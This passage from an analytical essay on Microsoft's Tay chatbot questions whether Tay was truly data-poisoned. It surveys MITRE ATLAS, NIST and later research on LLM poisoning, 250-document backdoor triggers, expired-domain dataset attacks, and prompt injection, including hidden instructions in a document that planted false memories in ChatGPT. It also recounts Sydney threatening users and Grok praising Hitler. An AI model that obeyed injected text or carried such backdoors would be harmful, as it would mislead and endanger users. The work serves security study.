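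The restrictions also blocked harmless remarks. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who spent more than a year trying Zo for Quartz, told it "I get bullied sometimes" and received sympathy. When she added "for being Muslim", Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also rebuffed a mention of a bar mitzvah, but not one of church on Sunday. These results suggest a filter that matched words in the user's message regardless of context. Such a filter would miss Zo's remark about the Quran, because the question that prompted it was about healthcare.

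Microsoft told Quartz that it was still refining Zo's boundaries, and Zo's responses to a few terms became somewhat milder after Quartz's enquiry. The company would not say why "bar mitzvah" triggered a refusal. It shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

### What executives said and what changed

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, addressed Tay's failure within days, at a company event that March. He said bots should be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful, and that "Tay was not up to these marks", according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*.

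In September 2016 Nadella told Quartz that one of his biggest lessons was to build AI that can withstand attacks, including a "corpus attack", his name for data poisoning. He was talking about AI security in general as well as Tay, and did not go as far as saying that users had poisoned Tay's data. He also said that Tay had been a prototype and not a product, and that the media no longer made the distinction. Microsoft had hardly made that distinction itself when it promoted Tay to young Americans as entertainment. Nadella conceded part of the critics' case when he asked whether a company should first launch such a bot on different material "and watch".

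Nadella later put more of the responsibility on the company. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, he said that Microsoft had to foresee such attacks and that making AI behave properly "is our accountability" (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). Diana Kelley, a cybersecurity executive at Microsoft, said in 2019 that learning from Tay had expanded the AI team's knowledge. In February 2023, the week Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot, chief technology officer Kevin Scott called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI (Fortune, 2023).

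Microsoft changed its procedures more slowly. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes how the company set up an internal ethics committee, Aether, in 2017. Aether drew members from engineering, sales and research but could only give advice. In 2018 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI to write and enforce binding policies. Staff now had to identify sensitive uses, such as systems that could injure somebody or deny them a loan, for the office and the committee to review before making recommendations to senior managers.

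IT Pro presents all this as a response to Tay, but Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, does not mention Tay in the remarks it quotes. Scott's comment is therefore better evidence of a connection. In 2020, most of the policies were still being piloted, and Crampton expected them to reach the whole company in 2021.

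## What security and AI safety researchers took from Tay

Security researchers mostly cite Tay as an example of data poisoning, often as the first outside a laboratory. Chatbot and AI safety researchers drew other lessons from it, about hostile users, keeping records of failures, and how companies release products. The best-known lesson, that users poisoned Tay, has the least evidence behind it.

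### Tay as the first real poisoning attack

Researchers had demonstrated poisoning attacks on spam filters and malware detectors since about 2006, mostly in their own experiments. In *Wild Patterns*, a 2017 survey of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli warned against treating poisoning as "an academic exercise in vitro". Their first real-world example was Tay. Citing only a WIRED article, they said it had posted racist comments "after being poisoned".

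Their own definition is stricter. An attacker adds a set of examples D′ to the training data D, and the developer trains the model on both. Training produces the parameters w*, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The attacker chooses D′ so that the resulting model makes as many mistakes as possible on clean data. The attack therefore works only by changing w*.

A user could dictate a post to Tay without changing the model. Dictation poisoned Tay, in Biggio and Roli's sense, only if the dictated sentence also entered Tay's data and altered what it later wrote to other people. Thomas looked for such an effect, found none and withdrew his claim that it had happened.

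MITRE nevertheless treats the effect as established. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" and divides it into four steps:

1. Users reached Tay through Twitter.
2. Tay used their messages as training data.
3. Users skewed that data with the echo command.
4. Tay then repeated the offensive language, unprompted, to "innocent users".

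Nobody disputes the first step. The second is plausible because Microsoft stored conversations to improve the service, but the company never said that it fed them back into Tay within hours. The only public evidence for the third and fourth steps is press reports. ATLAS in effect combines two rival explanations, dictation and teaching, by treating dictation as the way users taught Tay.

MITRE's entry cites four sources: the AI Incident Database, a database of AI vulnerabilities, an article in IEEE Spectrum and Peter Lee's apology. Lee had access to Tay's records, but he did not say in his apology what the vulnerability was.

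The ATLAS entry names Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, which could make it more credible. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft and MITRE released together in 2020. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that Microsoft had drawn on its experience with Tay for the matrix. Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* also calls Tay an early example of data poisoning and mentions the echo command. Microsoft's security staff may have seen logs that outsiders have not, but they have published none of them, and a company has an obvious reason to call its own failure an "attack" rather than an "untested feature".

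NIST (2025), the American standards agency, makes the strongest claim. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning calls Tay "the first example of a real-world poisoning attack". It also states as fact that Tay "was updated in real-time based on user interactions", though Microsoft never confirmed this. The taxonomy groups Tay with two other cases. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In the other, somebody submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, so that detectors would misclassify the family. Both systems kept learning from new samples, so they illustrate the risk of online learning better than Tay does.

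Ten years after the launch, INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, still classified Tay as a case of data poisoning and put it first among the real-world cases in a memorandum on the subject.

Developers who misdiagnose an attack may choose a defence that does not stop it. NIST describes a method that checks each new training example and rejects it if the model becomes less accurate after learning from it. This check could have protected Tay from learning bad behaviour from users, but it would not have stopped the posts that users dictated through the echo command. To block those, Microsoft needed to filter everything Tay published, including echoed text, or leave out the echo command.

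The command seems closer to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction. In another case in ATLAS, a researcher told a mathematics tool to ignore its instructions and print "Hello World", and the tool wrote code that did so. Tay's users had even less to do, because Tay was built to echo text. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter of a book on the security of language models, calls the Tay affair one of the first vulnerabilities specific to such models. But a programmer probably wrote the echo command by hand, and if so, it was an ordinary software flaw that could have occurred in a bot with no language model.

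### Errors that recur in later papers

In *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2020, but not online as a preprint until September 2025), Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues write that "there was no filter in place" to decide what Tay should learn. On the previous page they quote Lee's statement that Microsoft had implemented "a lot of filtering". The two statements are compatible if Lee meant a filter on replies and they mean one on learning, but nobody outside Microsoft knows whether a filter on learning existed. They also write that Tay learned the phrases it echoed, and they list the tweet about smoking cannabis as one result, though it came from Tay's accidental return a week later.

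Rivas and colleagues provide a useful table with times for four of Tay's posts. It puts more than twelve hours between the post calling humans "super cool" and the one about hating everybody, although they say Tay went from one to the other "in minutes".

It does not name a time zone, but the times fit between Tay's launch and its shutdown only if the clock was about twelve hours ahead of US Eastern time. In that case, the friendly post came eighteen minutes after Tay's first tweet. The post about hating everybody came at 8:59 pm Eastern, about an hour after the echo command appeared on 4chan. The other two, an attack on feminists and the post saying that Hitler was right, came in Tay's last twenty minutes. All three hostile posts therefore followed the discovery of the command, as one would expect if users had dictated them. But late posts would also be worse than early ones if users had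 taught Tay to be hostile, and people chose these four posts for their shock value.

*Decoding the Black Box* (2025), a paper on AI governance, blames Tay's failure on a lack of security measures "such as safeguards against data poisoning and adversarial inputs". The criticism about adversarial inputs is fair, because the echo command accepted them without an adequate check. The criticism about data poisoning again depends on the assumption that users changed what Tay had learned.

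### What poisoning can do now

Tay may be a poor example of data poisoning, but the threat is real, and later experiments have documented it much better. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, a 2023 study, tested the mechanism that people attribute to Tay, using chatbots that a developer periodically retrains on recent conversations with users. Software agents posed as users and fed the bots toxic conversation, which could make the retrained bots toxic. An attacker could also choose which kinds of message would trigger the toxic replies, and could weaken several existing defences by adapting to them. A chatbot can thus go wrong in the way the newspapers described if it is retrained on what its users write.

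An attacker can also reach the training data before a model's release. Biggio and Roli worried about this in 2017, because many developers build on the same large public datasets. ATLAS records a later demonstration by researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, so the content at an address can change after the list is compiled. In ten popular datasets, the researchers found enough expired domains for sale to make an attack possible. An attack could succeed by poisoning as little as 0.01 percent of the data.

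*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests that even this percentage is the wrong measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random words, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

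A hundred such documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model's training text was more than twenty times as long as the smallest's, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of it. One likely reason an attacker would not need more documents for a larger model is that the trigger appears almost nowhere else, so the model learns about it almost entirely from the planted documents. If Tay learned from its users at all, it would have been most vulnerable on obscure subjects for the same reason.

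The backdoor in this study was harmless, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for much larger models or for more dangerous behaviour, such as ignoring safety training. They also inserted their documents before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether users could change a finished chatbot in an afternoon.

Today's attackers can do that without touching the training data. Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and all of them reread the current conversation before they reply. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attacks on both kinds of text, which it calls memory and thread. In one ATLAS case, a researcher hid instructions in the header of a Google document, in tiny letters the same colour as the background. When a user asked ChatGPT about something in the document, it saved a list of false facts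 to its memory and would use them in all of that user's later chats.

This newer category may describe some of the posts that users did not dictate to Tay better than "Tay Poisoning" does. For example, Tay's apparent agreement with a user about the 9/11 attacks could have come from that user's last message alone. In ATLAS's terms, this would be manipulation of a thread, and its effect would end with the conversation.

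### Hostile users and the "Tay effect"

Chatbot researchers were more interested in what Tay posted than in how it came to post it. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan et al., 2021) sorts the harms that conversational systems can do into three kinds. In the "Instigator (Tay) effect", the system itself produces harmful content. In the "Yea-Sayer (ELIZA) effect", named after a 1960s chatbot that mostly reflected its users' statements back to them, the system agrees with, or responds badly to, something harmful a user has written. In the "Impostor effect", it gives unsafe advice in situations such as medical emergencies.

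The name suits only some of Tay's behaviour. The reply about Ricky Gervais is a clear case of instigation, since the user had asked a harmless question. A bot that repeats a slogan on request, or answers "Okay…" to a conspiracy theory, is closer to the yea-sayer. The difference matters in testing, because a developer who sends only polite questions may find instigation but will miss yea-saying, which appears only when somebody writes something vile. Most of what the trolls did to Tay amounted to a crude test for yea-saying.

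A developer who wants a bot to learn from its users needs a way to keep the useful lessons and discard the rest. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju et al., 2022) introduced a benchmark for this problem called SafetyMix. Models had to learn to tell safe language from toxic language using examples labelled by a mixture of "helpers", who label honestly, and "trolls", who may deliberately label toxic text as safe.

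They compared two ways of finding the trolls. One was to check each example separately and discard those that looked wrong. The other was to assess users by everything they had contributed, assuming that someone who gives one malicious label will probably give more. Assessing users worked better across a variety of settings, and the researchers got similar results with conversations from a chatbot in public use.

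A user's record is a good guide only if it is long enough. Many of the people who wrote to Tay on 23 March had never written to it before, and a troll could open a new account in minutes. Microsoft could have let Tay learn only from people with a longer history, but Tay would then have learned almost nothing on its first day. The method would not have affected the echo command, which did not depend on what Tay had learned.

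### Tay in the AI safety debate of 2016

In 2016, AI safety was a small field, and much of it was concerned with systems far more capable than Tay. Its early reactions to the chatbot were modest. Inverse's *Did Microsoft's Tay Fail the Turing Test?* (2016) quoted Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University and later a senior policy researcher at OpenAI. The Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Brundage said that a lot of Tay's comments seemed human-like, but that producing teenage remarks on Twitter was not the broad ability Turing had in mind. He also noticed that Tay repeated what users said: "Most humans would not just repeat after you, everything you said." He did not present Tay as a warning about advanced AI, and his remark fits the evidence better than much of the later commentary.

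In October 2016, Roman Yampolskiy and Spellchecker published *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, which lists failures of AI systems since the 1950s, including a Twitter bot that became abusive. They predicted that such failures would become more frequent and more serious, and that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. Tay belongs on such a list whatever caused its posts, but its inclusion adds little support to the prediction, because a list of reported failures does not show how many systems were in use or how many worked.

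*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential paper in the field, appeared three months after Tay and does not mention it. It is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend, and mentions security against malicious attackers only as a related field. One of the five problems it describes, distributional shift, applies to Tay. This problem occurs when a system meets inputs unlike those it was trained on and handles them badly. Microsoft had tested Tay on participants in its own studies before releasing it on Twitter, where 4chan users targeted it.

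Tay is Incident 6 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Incidents are numbered in the order they were entered. The page collects 28 reports, from launch-week news stories to a Wikipedia article, so it is a good starting point for reading the press coverage, but it does not contain an independent investigation.

Its labels need more caution. One set lists Tay's data input as "Twitter users' input", which leaves out the public data and the comedians' material that Microsoft described. The same set rates Tay's autonomy as "medium", a category for systems whose actions a human oversees, although nothing suggests that staff approved Tay's tweets before they appeared. Another set, which software assigned, lists the AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional, while ATLAS lists the actor as "4chan Users". Anyone counting incidents by cause would therefore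 classify Tay differently depending on the catalogue they used.

### Sydney and Grok

The practical lesson from Tay was to release chatbots more carefully, and Microsoft partly followed it with its next famous bot. On 7 February 2023, the company opened a chat version of its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model, to a limited group and put others on a waiting list. Conversations were private unless users shared them. Within days, users were posting transcripts of the bot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulting or threatening them. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

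Microsoft explained in a blog post on 15 February that the model could lose track of which question it was answering in sessions of fifteen or more questions, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of users' messages. Two days later the company limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty per day. It did not take the bot offline, and it began to relax the limits within a week.

The limited release reduced the harm, since a hostile reply reached one person instead of appearing on a public feed. Microsoft still did not find the fault in time, because it had not expected people to chat for so long. The company repeated Lee's 2016 argument that it can improve such a product only by letting people use it. The argument was more persuasive this time, because Microsoft had kept the first audience small and had a remedy that matched its diagnosis.

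The case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looks much more like Tay's. Grok answers users publicly on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology four days later, xAI blamed a change to the software around the language model, not to the model itself. The change had been active for sixteen hours, about as long as Tay's first run.

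xAI wrote that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to the posts of X users, including extremist ones. The company ran tests with different parts of Grok's instructions removed and identified the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. xAI switched off Grok's public replies, removed the code and promised to publish the new instructions. This was a far more specific explanation than Microsoft ever gave for Tay, though it came from the company alone, and it leaves open why the model responded to a few lines about tone by praising Hitler.

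According to Microsoft and xAI, neither Sydney nor Grok had changed through online learning from its users. Both reflected the text they were given. Grok had been answering people on X for months before xAI changed its instructions, so a cautious launch could not have prevented the failure. xAI needed to test the new instructions on hostile posts before putting them into use.
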